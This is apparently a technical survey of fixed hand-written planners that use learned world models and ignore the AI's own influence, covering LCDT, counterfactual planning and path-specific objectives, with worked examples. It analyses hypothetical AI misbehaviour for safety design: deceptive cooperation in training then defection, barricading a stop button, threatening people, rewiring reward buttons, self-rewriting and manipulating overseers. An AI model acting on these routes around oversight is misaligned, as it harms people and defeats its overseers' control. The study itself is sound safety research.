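# Influence-Blind Choice by a Fixed Planner Around a Learned Network

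## Why put the choice rule outside the network

In influence-blind choice, a system scores each option as if taking it would have no effect on certain things the designer specifies, usually other people, the system's overseers, or the system's own later decisions. The purpose is safety. If the scores leave out an action's effect on an overseer's judgement, a system that always takes the highest-scoring action has nothing to gain from manipulating the overseer, at least through changes to that judgement.

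Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a news recommender graded on how well it predicts clicks can improve its grade either by predicting better or by changing its readers, or driving some of them away, until those who remain are easier to predict. The second way depends on self-influence, the effect of a system's own outputs on its later inputs, its later choices or the agents around it. An influence-blind recommender would compute its scores as if what it showed readers had no effect on their tastes.

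Training a neural network to choose this way is harder than it sounds, because the training score depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently, and they may give different outputs on new examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example from a game in which agents collect apples, and shields protect them from monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, which were too short for the monsters to run out. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after the first 25 steps, which made shields useless, but the agent still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. In the short episodes, "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" had led to much the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization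 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that still played a game's levels skilfully in new conditions but no longer pursued the coins they had trained to collect.

Those agents had ordinary goals, but Krueger and colleagues tested influence-blindness itself. Their learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past, in which cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. They set the learner to count only the current round's reward, so it ought to defect every time. Simple learners did, but Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. The learner tended to repeat its last action, so in its experience cooperation mostly came with the higher reward produced by cooperating the round before. Five runs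 of a toy game can't establish how often this happens elsewhere, but they show that leaving future rewards out of the training objective does not guarantee that a learner will act as if only the current round mattered.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on agents that do not plan ahead, argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. Its test case is a button that pays 1 now and costs 10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it, yet an agent can care only about its present reward and still refrain. Suppose the cost falls on every agent after step 1,000 and the agent does not know which step it is at. Pressing is a bad bet once the agent thinks the chance of being past step 1,000 is above 10%. The agent may also refrain because its goal is to leave the button alone, which is itself a myopic goal. Commenters disagreed about how much training can do. One thought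 that encouraging myopia through behavioural incentives was probably very difficult, if not impossible. Another expected current methods to push reward-seeking agents towards the myopic choice, provided the training environments were similar enough to the later ones. That condition is important because the situations that matter most for safety are the ones a training set is least likely to contain.

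The alternative is to train the network only to predict and to put the rule in a fixed planner. The planner is a hand-written, untrained program that queries the network about each candidate action and selects one by the rule, which anyone can read in its source code. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, specified several agents with roughly this design. The 2021 post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a rule for ignoring one's influence on other agents, and lists applying it on top of learned multi-level world models as one possible use. More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argued for the same division of labour on broader grounds. They maintain that predicting what agents will do is different from being an agent, so a network can predict while explicit, auditable code supplies whatever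 agency the system needs. Their code may take consequences into account, so it is not necessarily influence-blind.

### The parts

A *world model* is a learned function that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. A commuter uses one when she estimates that the ring road will take forty minutes at eight. A *policy* is a rule that turns situations into actions, such as her habit of taking the ring road unless it snows. A *reward* is a number that grades an outcome, such as the minutes she has left for coffee. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates the world model from the policy, planner and reward that use its predictions. The fixed-planner design needs this separation.

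A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. For example, one arrow might run from rain to traffic and another from traffic to a commuter's arrival time. A *decision node* is a variable the chooser sets, such as the commuter's route. These graphs show where a motive for influence can arise. According to a theorem in *Agent Incentives* (2021), a graph with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the chooser's utility. For a recommender, the chain might run from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to clicks. A *cut* removes an arrow from the planner's graph and replaces the lost dependence with a fixed distribution. Cutting any arrow in the chain breaks it. The *planning world* is the model, possibly altered by cuts, in which the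 planner scores its actions before carrying them out in the real world.

The *do-operator* distinguishes setting an action from observing it. The observational query P(y | a) is how often y occurs among the recorded cases where a occurred. The interventional query P(y | do(a)) is how likely y is if something outside the usual course of events sets the action to a. For example, commuters on the ring road may arrive late more often than others because they take it on days when the centre is jammed. If a coin toss sent people there, they might well arrive early. A planner sets its action, so it needs answers to interventional queries. Bengio and colleagues apply the operator to their system's own published forecasts, because a forecast can alter the events it is about.

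Systems often include two more learned parts to save computation. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a situation, given how the system will go on acting, much as the commuter can tell at a familiar junction how late she will be. A *policy prior* is a learned distribution over actions that determines which ones a search examines first, like the three routes that come to her mind out of the hundreds on the map. *Distillation* goes further and trains a network to output directly what the slower planner would have chosen, as when she drives to work without thinking about routes. All three make the system faster by moving some of the choosing back into learned numbers.

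### One turn of the cycle

With made-up figures, a recommender built on this plan would go through the following steps.

1. The planner observes the situation: a certain reader has opened the app.
2. It proposes candidate actions. Say there are two, a sober article and an inflammatory one.
3. It queries the world model about each. The model predicts that the sober article will bring 4 clicks today and leave a 10% chance that the reader is agitated tomorrow. For the inflammatory article it predicts 3 clicks and a 60% chance. Tomorrow an agitated reader will click 9 times and a calm one 5 times.
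4. It applies the cut between article and mood. The 10% and the 60% drop out, and a fixed 20% replaces both.
5. It scores the actions. Tomorrow is now worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 clicks whichever article the reader sees, so the sober one scores 9.8 and the inflammatory one 8.8.
6. It acts in the real world, and shows the sober article.
7. It stores the situation, the action and what followed, as data for later training.

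Without step 4 the scores would have been 9.4 and 10.4, and the reader would have got the inflammatory article. In symbols, let s be the situation, h the reader's mood tomorrow, y the outcome and R the reward. The uncut planner computes

score(a) = Σ_h P(h | s, do(a)) Σ_y P(y | s, do(a), h) R(y),

and the cut puts a fixed Q(h) where P(h | s, do(a)) stood. Nothing else changes. In particular the network does not change. The LCDT post counts it as an advantage that the cuts exist only at decision time, since the agent can then keep, and go on improving, an accurate model of a world in which its actions do influence people. The price is that knowledge of the influence remains inside the network, one query away from the planner.

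Designs differ most over the last step. Holtman's agents learn continuously. Every observation joins a growing record, from which the learning system builds its next predictor. Bengio and colleagues forbid this loop within a training run. The dataset stays fixed, and no result of deploying the predictor may be used to reward, rank or select it. Any such results observed later may be added, as ordinary observations, to an enlarged dataset for a subsequent run.

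### Correct code and correct behaviour

A reader can easily check that the planner's code obeys the rule. In the recommender, this means finding the line where the fixed 20% goes in and checking that the model's own percentages don't reach the score through any other line. Reading the code can't establish that the whole system, learned parts included, behaves as the rule intends, because most of the numbers in the score come from the network. People who describe designs like this tend to confuse the two claims.

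Suppose an earlier version of the recommender showed inflammatory articles in long runs. Most readers who saw one in the recorded data were already agitated by the one before, and they clicked a lot. A network that learns from this data may predict 5 clicks today for the inflammatory article, when showing it to the present reader would bring only 3. The planner applies its cut as before, and the inflammatory article wins with a score of 5 + 5.8 = 10.8 against 9.8. The code is correct, but the power of such articles to agitate readers has still determined the choice by inflating the prediction of today's clicks, which the cut does not change.

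This is a *leak*, meaning any route by which an influence removed by a cut still affects the planner's choice of action. Here the route ran through the *behaviour policy*, the rule that chose the actions in the training data. The network's output was a reasonable answer to an observational query, but the planner used it as the answer to an interventional one.

Holtman's paper has a similar gap. One of his agents plans in a world where its stop button has no effect, so it has no direct reason to keep people away from the button. A real build could still damage the button, he writes. Another goal may give the agent a reason to, a random exploratory action may hit the wrong thing, or the learned model may be wrong in a way that makes the best action in the planning world wreck the button in the real one. Many techniques lower these risks, but he writes that none provably brings them to zero.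 A perfect record on past data is weak evidence that the learned model is right, because a predictor that only stores which situation followed which, and ignores the action, can match every observation it has seen. Holtman expects a preference for compact predictors, together with some random exploration, to weed out such cases usually, but this is a claim about learning that inspecting the planner cannot confirm.

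A leak can occur even if the network has no goals. The network may accurately predict slightly the wrong quantity, and the planner then chooses on that basis. In the second kind of failure, goals appear inside the network. Suppose training produced a predictor whose forecasts were tilted towards whatever keeps readers agitated. It would underestimate clicks on the sober article and overestimate clicks on the inflammatory one, and the planner would use those estimates to choose. Closing every leak would not help, because such a predictor could slant answers that have nothing to do with any cut. The two failures also require different tests. To find a leak, one varies the forbidden influence and checks whether the choice changes with it. To detect goals, Bengio and colleagues propose a statistical signature: the system reliably brings about an outcome that behaviour without a goal would almost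 never reach.

They also argue that such predictors should be rare. Their bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is a product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those at any given level of training loss. The second is how much training can multiply that share. They argue that the first is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that the second is small because nothing in the training signal rewards consequences. They do not support these arguments with measurements of an actual system, and they grant that an optimiser hidden in the weights remains a concern. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the same programme, also allows that agentic properties might emerge unintentionally in a system designed to have none. The 2026 bound applies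 only to a single predictor behind a guardrail that withholds answers it estimates to be harmful. It does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, including those that use a fixed planner.

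## Choice rules that ignore the agent's own influence

The recommender's planner replaced two predicted probabilities with a fixed 20%. That example didn't explain where the 20% came from, or why the graph was cut between the article and the reader's mood rather than elsewhere. An exact rule has to settle both. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, was an early attempt. It describes an AI that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect its actions have on the source code of the program that determines the reward. Such an AI has no incentive to rewrite the code. LCDT, counterfactual planning and path-specific objectives develop this idea in different ways.

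### Two reports and an overseer

Suppose a system must hand in one of two reports. Report A earns a reward of 1 immediately, and an overseer then grants another 1 with probability 0.3. Report B earns only 0.8 immediately, but the overseer then grants another 1 with probability 0.9. An ordinary planner scores A at 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and B at 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so it hands in B.

If we now cut the arrow from the report to the overseer's decision and fix the chance of a grant at 0.6, the average of the two figures, report A scores 1.6 and report B scores 1.4, so A wins. The grant still adds to both scores, but by the same amount, so only the immediate earnings separate the reports.

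The real overseer still responds to what she reads, so a system that hands in A gets 1.3 on average, not the 1.6 its planner computed. That is 0.4 less than the 1.7 it would have averaged with B. Whether this difference is a loss depends on why she prefers B. The cut has removed a reason to flatter her if B is flattery, but a reason to be useful if B is clearer and more useful. The probabilities are the same either way, so a planner that has only these probabilities can't distinguish the two cases.

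### LCDT

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed LCDT, or Lonely CDT, in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. CDT is causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. An LCDT agent first cuts the last link on every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, then chooses as CDT would in the altered causal graph. Because it cuts only the last link, the agent can still fully account for everything its action does before another decision is involved, such as a long report using up the office's paper.

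The overseer's decision now needs a distribution that does not depend on the report. Shimi and Hubinger give the agent a fixed prior over its own action and average over it. If D is the overseer's decision and π₀ the prior, then

P_cut(D) = Σ_a′ π₀(a′) P(D | do(a′)).

A prior of one half on each report gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, the figure used above. Shimi and Hubinger do not know how to compute the right prior, but they point out that it makes no difference in their own test problems. The prior does not affect the choice between the reports here either. Putting 90% on A lowers the chance of a grant to 0.36 and the scores to 1.36 and 1.16, so A still leads by 0.2.

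The prior starts to matter when the agent and another agent both affect an outcome, and the agent can do so along a path with no other agent on it. Say a grant is worth 1.5 after report B, because B contains a cheaper design to spend it on. If p is the chance of a grant, A scores 1 + p and B scores 0.8 + 1.5p, so B scores higher whenever p is above 0.4. B wins by 1.7 to 1.6 under the even prior, but A wins by 1.36 to 1.34 under the prior with 90% on A. Two planners with the same code and world model would therefore hand in different reports if they used these two priors, and the rule does not specify which prior to use. The alternative to Olah and Taylor's formula in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* also depends on a prior, because making a variable artificially independent of the action requires an implicit distribution over actions.

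In a comment on LCDT, Holtman asked whether the prior may draw on events before the decision. He saw this as a tuning parameter that trades the suppression of manipulation against economic usefulness. In his example, a footballer kicks harder to the left. If the prior reflects a habit of kicking left, the goalkeeper in the planning world tends to run left, and the best shot may then be to the right. Holtman called this a kind of deception and suggested a random prior, which removes the gain from surprising the keeper. He had first described a single shot, where the keeper's move does not depend on the kick and LCDT has no link to cut, but he accepted the correction that the keeper must learn from earlier shots. Another commenter doubted that the kick was deceptive, since it openly reveals what the agent wants.

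Shimi and Hubinger worked through several small problems on paper. In Imitation, the agent earns 1 for matching the action of a human who takes one option a quarter of the time and the other the rest of the time. LCDT and CDT both pick the likelier option. In the iterated version, the agent knows what the human will do in every round except the last. If the agent has been wrong in every earlier round, the human copies its last action. Otherwise, the human chooses at random. The reward in the last round is large enough to make early failure worthwhile, so CDT fails on purpose until then. LCDT cuts the links from the early actions to the human's last choice, so it gets each early round right.

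In Shimi and Hubinger's deception problem, an agent can't tell whether it is at a training node, where there is an overseer, or a deployment node, where there is none. Defecting ends the run and earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment. Cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent to the next node, with no memory of the last. With one training node followed by one deployment node, an agent that cooperates with probability p has an expected payoff of (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 3/8. An ordinary agent therefore has a reason to cooperate some of the time in the hope of defecting later. An LCDT agent assumes that its action makes no difference where there is an overseer, so it considers only the deployment nodes and always defects. They want this result because an agent that always defects will do so in front of the overseer.

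In a further problem, the agent must match the output of HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting simulated people, who consult further simulated people. In one version, the agent can first rewrite its own algorithm and its model of HCH. CDT does so because a simpler model is easier to match. LCDT cuts the links out of the rewriting decision, so it is indifferent to rewriting, and Shimi and Hubinger assume that it will then do nothing because that takes the least effort. They also tried a looser rule that cuts links only after the first later decision. An agent using that rule rewrote itself in every problem that allowed rewriting except Imitation, and it went back to failing on purpose in the iterated game.

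### Counterfactual planning

Holtman describes an agent with two models. The *learning world* represents the real situation, including the growing record o from which the agent builds its predictor L. The *planning world* starts from the current situation s and uses L and a reward function R to project what would follow. At every time step, the agent builds a new planning world, finds the policy that collects the most reward in it, and takes that policy's action in the real world. If the planning world is the best projection available, Holtman calls the agent a factual planner. A counterfactual planner uses a planning world that its designer deliberately made inaccurate.

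His stop-button agent has a mode m, which is either "go" or "stop". In the real world the mode changes to "stop" when somebody presses the button, when a time limit runs out, or when the planner's expected utility exceeds a set maximum. The last condition guards against a sudden rise in the agent's power. If π*_p is the best policy in the planning world, the agent follows

π(o, s, m) = π*_p(s) if m = go, and does nothing if m = stop.

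The planning world contains no mode, which is why pressing the button has no effect there.

Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips an hour for 10 hours. Someone has a 50% chance of stopping it after the first hour, unless it spends that hour barricading the stop button. Under an accurate model, plain production yields an expected 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 clips, and barricading yields 90. In the planning world the figures are 100 and 90, so the machine makes paperclips from the start. Half the time, someone then stops it after an hour, as intended.

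LCDT would remove the arrow from the machine's action to the person's decision to press, whereas Holtman keeps that arrow and removes the effect of the press on what the machine does next. He defines an agent as indifferent to a variable if replacing the variable's distribution with any other would leave the expected utility unchanged. Breaking every chain of arrows that leads through the variable to the reward is enough to make the agent indifferent. He notes that deleting the reward altogether would also always work, but it would cut the agent off from its task. The difficulty is choosing a cut that still leaves useful behaviour.

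A second design lets people type an improved reward function into a terminal. A factual planner would compare making 10 paperclips with typing in a function that always returns 10^10000. Even a 1% chance of winning a fight over the terminal would justify starting one. Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning world so that every future step is scored by the current reward function, and the agent therefore gains nothing by typing in a new one.

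### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin with the variable that needs protecting. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their rule scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable behaved as it would have done under some default action. With Z for the delicate variable, ā for the default, π for the policy the agent expects to follow later and U for total reward,

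score(a) = E[U], given action a now, π afterwards, and Z set to Z_ā.

Here Z_ā is the value Z would have taken after ā. In the graph, the rule removes the arrows into Z from the agent's present and later actions and from the parts of the world those actions change. It counts every other path in full. Farquhar and colleagues wrote the rule as a training objective, but a fixed planner could compute the same score directly.

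With the overseer's decision as the delicate variable, the default takes over the job of LCDT's prior:

| How the planner treats the overseer | Chance of a grant | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.3 after A, 0.9 after B | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| LCDT, even prior | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| LCDT, 90% prior on A | 0.36 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| Path-specific, default A | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Path-specific, default B | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

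Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing but clears the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. The short path is then worth nothing whether or not the agent pushes, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

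If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent plans from the new position and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that moved at random 10% of the time and so occasionally barged by accident. Its average return was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting a penalty of 11 for barging that the agent did not know about. A rigid agent that never used the short path would have had a lower return after the penalty. However, the rule gives the agent no reason to spare the person, so the agent would barge if barging itself gave a reward of 2.

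Farquhar and colleagues prefer to set the default by simulating how the delicate variable would evolve under a policy that people trust. Failing that, a designer can use a rule of thumb for how the variable usually drifts, or freeze it at its present value. The default must not depend on the candidate action, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence the variable returns. For effects that take more than one time step, experiments alone cannot determine the score, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

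### What the agent can no longer do

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door. Its world model may predict that people open doors on request, but after the cut, asking scores no better than keeping quiet. The same thing happens when a human supplies the reward. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's problems, a human approves or disapproves of the agent's answer, and an LCDT agent is indifferent between the answers even when it can predict which one the human wants. Holtman commented that a random policy therefore does as well as any other in the planning world, so the agent stops responding to its reward and has no economic use.

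One answer is to keep people out of the causal path from the agent's decision to its reward. If a sensor or a program supplies the reward, LCDT cuts no links on that path, so the agent may perform well while having no incentive to manipulate bystanders. A person's judgement can still enter as a frozen model of her preferences, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as a special case of holding the delicate variable fixed. The agent then gains nothing by changing her mind, but it also doesn't benefit when she reconsiders, and any mistakes in the model remain.

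Shimi and Hubinger concede the door example but hope to use LCDT agents to simulate other systems, with HCH as the main candidate. Such an agent earns utility only from how closely its output matches HCH's, and it can improve the match without influencing anybody. Joe Collman, a commenter, replied that an accurate simulation of people would itself contain parts that count as agents. If an adjustment to the simulation worked partly through those parts, LCDT would misjudge the adjustment's effects. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He thought LCDT would push the agent towards simulating people by means that involve no agents, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently. Nobody in the exchange had built such a system, so LCDT's competitiveness depends on a use whose feasibility is unknown.

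The cuts also stop an agent from preparing for events. A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* considered a coin flip that matters only because it affects whether someone presses a shutdown button. The AI ignores the effect through the button, so it ignores the coin too. The commenter wanted an AI that would notice signs of a coming shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Holtman's stop-button agent has the same shortcoming. Because it never stops in its planning world, it would begin pouring a vat of molten metal even a minute before its time limit.

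### Routes around the cut

The overseer in the two-report example controls the grant by approving or refusing. Suppose the agent could give up 0.1 to alter the payment system so that a refusal also pays out. Report A would then be worth 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9, with or without the cut, and the agent would tamper with the system. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* raised this problem using an example with two buttons. The agent cannot expect to change which button a person presses, but it can swap the wires so that each button does what the other did before.

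The reply was that an LCDT agent would do this openly. It assumes its actions have no effect on what observers think, so it has no reason to hide the rewiring, and overseers should catch it during training. The commenter largely accepted this but objected that if developers train away every rewiring they notice, the final agent may have only the ones they missed. The defender of LCDT admitted that he did not know how to correct a bad incentive once training had exposed it.

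Holtman found a similar weakness in the stop-button agent. If its reward counts only paperclips, the planner may discover that it could get a lot of them by threatening to kill people unless they help. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the modelled people think like real ones, and they are more likely to give in if they can't reach the button. The plan therefore starts with barricading it. Holtman calls this an *indirect incentive*, because the agent values control of the button only for its effect on something else. The incentive disappears if the overseers would always reach the button first. If the plan is likely to succeed, the planner's expected utility may also exceed the set maximum, which would stop the agent before it begins, but Holtman does not claim this will happen every time.

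LCDT would remove the incentive to make threats, since it cuts the link from the threat to the decision to comply. The same cut also prevents the agent from asking someone to open a door. Holtman's narrower cut leaves the agent able to deal with people, and therefore able to threaten them.

Some indirect incentives involve no other decision. The agent with the input terminal is indifferent to the signal the terminal sends, but it could still use the terminal's metal to make paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory in the real world and keep cheaper scrap metal nearby, so that the learned model includes both facts. In simulations from his earlier work, people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, which had odd effects on what the agent did in reality. He warns that giving these people imaginary weapons to deter the agent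 from fighting could make the terminal agent more dangerous.

An agent can influence something even without an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues say that a delicate variable must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. Their experiment used the simulated recommender of Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and treated users' preferences as delicate. In this simulation, users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of choosing the default reduced the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, so it speeds up the drift whether or not it has an incentive to.

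This limits what any of the rules can guarantee. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives the example of a recommender that keeps showing cats because it ignores how a first post about pandas would change a user's opinion. The construction removes the incentive to change the user's mind, but posts still affect opinions in the real world. If the posts that best fit a user's present views also happened to radicalise that user, the recommender would still show them, even with no incentive to radicalise anyone.

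### Planning worlds that contradict themselves

Cutting a link can make the agent's planning world inconsistent. Joe Collman imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a man's kite. The man will probably steer the kite left or right, and because of the cut, the agent keeps that prediction whichever action it considers. When it considers burning the kite, its planning world may include a 99% chance that the kite no longer exists and an 80% chance that the man is flying it.

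Holtman pictured the man going through the motions, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. He pointed out that a causal model never crashes on such a case, because it always returns a score for every action. But he worried that the scores could be bad enough to make the planner choose badly, because the cut can push the model's learned functions far outside the situations they were trained on.

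Collman also noticed that the result depends on the structure of the graph. In the uncut model, the kite survives exactly when nobody burns it, and also exactly when the man can still fly it. If the graph derives the kite's existence from whether anyone burns it, the planning world has no kite after the fire. If the graph derives it from whether the man can still fly it, the kite is still there. The two graphs make the same predictions until the cut is applied. Collman also gave the example of an agent that might delete itself to free some memory. If an arrow runs straight from deletion to free memory, deletion looks attractive. If the path runs through the memory that the agent's later self takes up, deletion frees nothing in the planning world. This is a serious difficulty with a learned world model, because training for accurate prediction does not favor the graph in which the cut behaves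 sensibly.

Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because he saw LCDT's purpose as producing an agent that is never deceptive, which is a weaker aim than producing one with good goals. An agent inclined to delete itself would do so in training, where its developers could see and correct it. The contradictions would also not spoil what it learns, because learning uses the uncut model. Collman answered that such an agent would accept any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain, so long as the harm ran through a cut link, and so would behave unacceptably under almost any goal. Hubinger's defence works only if training includes the situations in which the agent would do harm.

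To repair this, Collman suggested sending all the effects of an action through a prediction of what other agents will be able to do, and applying the cut to that prediction. This removes the contradiction, but the agent now expects the fire to leave the kite intact, and it may conclude that most of its actions achieve very little. Holtman's planning worlds are less exposed to the problem because his stop-button agent plans in a world where its own computer runs different software, and such a world could exist.

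### Plans of more than one step

LCDT cuts the links to the agent's own later decisions as well as to other people's. CDT handles a long plan by predicting how the present action will affect later ones. An LCDT agent can't do this, so whether it starts a long plan depends on its prior over its later actions. Suppose building a factory costs 1 today, and running it tomorrow earns 5. An LCDT agent assigns a fixed probability r to running the factory tomorrow, whatever it does today. Building scores −1 + 5r and not building scores 0, so it builds if r is above 0.2. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledged this possibility. A commenter proposed a prior on which the agent expects to do nothing ever again, which sets r to 0 and prevents such plans. A prior on which the agent expects to go on choosing much as it does now would allow them.

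No choice of r works for a plan whose later step must depend on what the earlier step finds out. Suppose a traveller can give up 0.1 of reward to consult a map before taking one of two roads, and only the correct road gives a reward of 1. If she plans as though her choice of road will be independent of the map, she expects no benefit from the map and never looks at it. The same commenter worried that, without long-term planning, an LCDT agent would not think a problem through or gather the background knowledge it needed.

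A planner that searches over whole sequences of actions avoids much of this. It chooses once among plans such as "build, then run", so it has no links to later decisions of its own to cut. Building and running the factory scores −1 + 5 = 4. Links to other people's decisions can stay cut, so the agent still has no reason to fail on purpose in the iterated imitation game.

A plain sequence still makes poor use of the map, because an agent following "look, then go left" goes left whatever the map shows. The planner needs conditional plans, such as "look, then take the road marked", but there are far more of these. With ten actions and five steps, there are 100,000 sequences. If each step can also turn up one of two observations, there are 31 possible points of choice and 10^31 conditional plans. Planners avoid listing them all by working backwards from the best later choice in each situation.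 But then an earlier action affects a later choice by changing the situation, which is the self-influence LCDT is meant to remove. Holtman's agents plan this way, optimising a whole policy at once. Path-specific objectives also let later actions respond to earlier ones, under the policy the agent expects to follow, and remove only the effects on the delicate variable.

A planner that searches over plans sets the later actions itself, so it still assumes they will happen even if an earlier step damages the machinery that has to choose them. It therefore has no reason to rewrite or protect its own decision procedure. Holtman expects a planning agent to be mostly indifferent to whatever lies between its computer's input and output registers. It might crash the real machine by moving some of those parts to get at the inputs.

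The other drawback is that the agent again makes long-term plans, including some that people would not want. Holtman also describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead. It never develops abilities that would help only after those N steps, and people can check its plans more easily. Shimi and Hubinger had rejected time limits of this kind because they knew of no way to estimate an N large enough for the agent to be competent but too small to give it time to deceive.

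## How a fixed planner uses a learned network

A choice rule scores actions, but it does not determine which actions to score. With only two reports to choose from, the planner can score both. But a robot arm can move in countless slightly different ways, and a game of chess soon branches into more lines of play than any computer could check. Two kinds of planner handle this by considering only some of the possibilities. Model-predictive control draws possible plans at random and improves the best of them, while tree search builds a branching record of possible futures. Both can run on a learned world model.

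The systems described here all use ordinary versions of these planners, which count every effect the model predicts and apply no influence-blind rule. They still give the best evidence on how well a fixed planner can work with a learned network, and their code shows where a cut would have to go.

### Model-predictive control

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used model-predictive control to operate robot arms in two laboratories. Their world model has two learned parts. The encoder, which they trained on more than a million hours of internet video, turns a camera image into a grid of numbers called features. The predictor, which they trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, takes the current features, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the features of the next image. A person sets the task with a picture of the finished result, such as a cup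 in the gripper. The planner then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T with the lowest cost,

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁,

where ẑ_T is the predicted grid of features after the last action, z_g is the grid for the goal picture, and the bars stand for the total of the absolute differences between them.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, built larger predictors of the same kind, with up to 8 billion parameters and data from 12 types of robot. On a real arm, their system repeats these steps:

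1. The encoder processes the latest camera images.
2. The planner draws 4,096 random sequences of five actions. Each action moves the gripper a short way and can open or close it.
3. The predictor computes the features after the first action, takes its own output as the starting point for the second, and continues to the fifth.
4. The planner keeps the 20 sequences whose final features are closest to the goal picture's.
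5. It shifts the centre and spread of its random draws towards those 20 and returns to step 2. It goes round 15 times for the first plan and 10 times for each later one.
6. The arm carries out the first two actions of the plan at the centre of the final draws.
7. The planner starts again, centring its new draws on the unused part of the old plan.

Engineers call steps 2 to 5 the *cross-entropy method*. Suppose the gripper has to move 8 cm to the right. The first draws might centre on 0, and the best of them might be moves of 5, 6 and 10 cm. The next draws then centre on about 7, so more of them land near 8. Ten rounds of 4,096 five-step sequences require 204,800 predictions for two movements of the arm. Zholus and colleagues spread this work over many processors, so planning takes several seconds.

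The encoder and predictor are learned. The random draws, the ranking and the scoring formula are hand-written, but the formula measures distance between learned features, so the network also affects which outcomes count as close to the goal. Some hand-written limits are meant to protect the planner from the network's mistakes. For example, Assran and colleagues capped each movement at about 13 cm because larger movements were unusual in the training data.

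A cut belongs in step 3, and it has to act on every predicted step. Suppose the recommender planned several days of articles this way. Monday's article affects the reader's mood on Tuesday, which affects both Tuesday's clicks and Wednesday's mood. If the planner put in its fixed 20% only for Wednesday, an inflammatory article on Monday would still gain from Tuesday's extra clicks. The planner therefore has to replace the mood each day before using it to predict the next. With h for mood, s for the situation, and Q for the fixed distribution, it draws

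h_{t+1} ~ Q(h) instead of h_{t+1} ~ P(h | s_t, do(a_t)).

The planner should also test every sequence against the same set of moods drawn from Q. If it drew a separate mood for each of the 4,096 sequences, about a fifth of them would be tested on an agitated reader, who clicks more. Nearly all of the best 20 would come from that fifth, and the planner would end up choosing articles to suit agitated readers even though most readers are calm. The robot systems would pose a further difficulty, because their predictors output a grid of features with no separate entry for a bystander's mood or decision.

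Like the traveller who ignores the map, the robot planner doesn't account for its own later choices. It scores each sequence as if the arm will carry out all five actions, even though it will choose again after two. This does not limit its influence on other people. Step 7 also lets one decision affect the next without going through the world model, because the old plan determines where the new search begins. A cut inside the world model would not remove that self-influence.

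### What the robot planners achieve

Assran and colleagues ran each task ten times in each laboratory, without any training on the robots there. The arm reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a network that imitates recorded demonstrations and has no planner, picked up and placed the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. However, people did some of the arm's planning for the pick-and-place task by supplying two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination.

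Speed was one reason for predicting features instead of whole images. In a comparison where the planner planned only one action ahead, it took 16 seconds per action with the feature-predicting network. With Cosmos, a world model that generates video, it took 4 minutes per action even though it evaluated a tenth as many candidate actions, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place.

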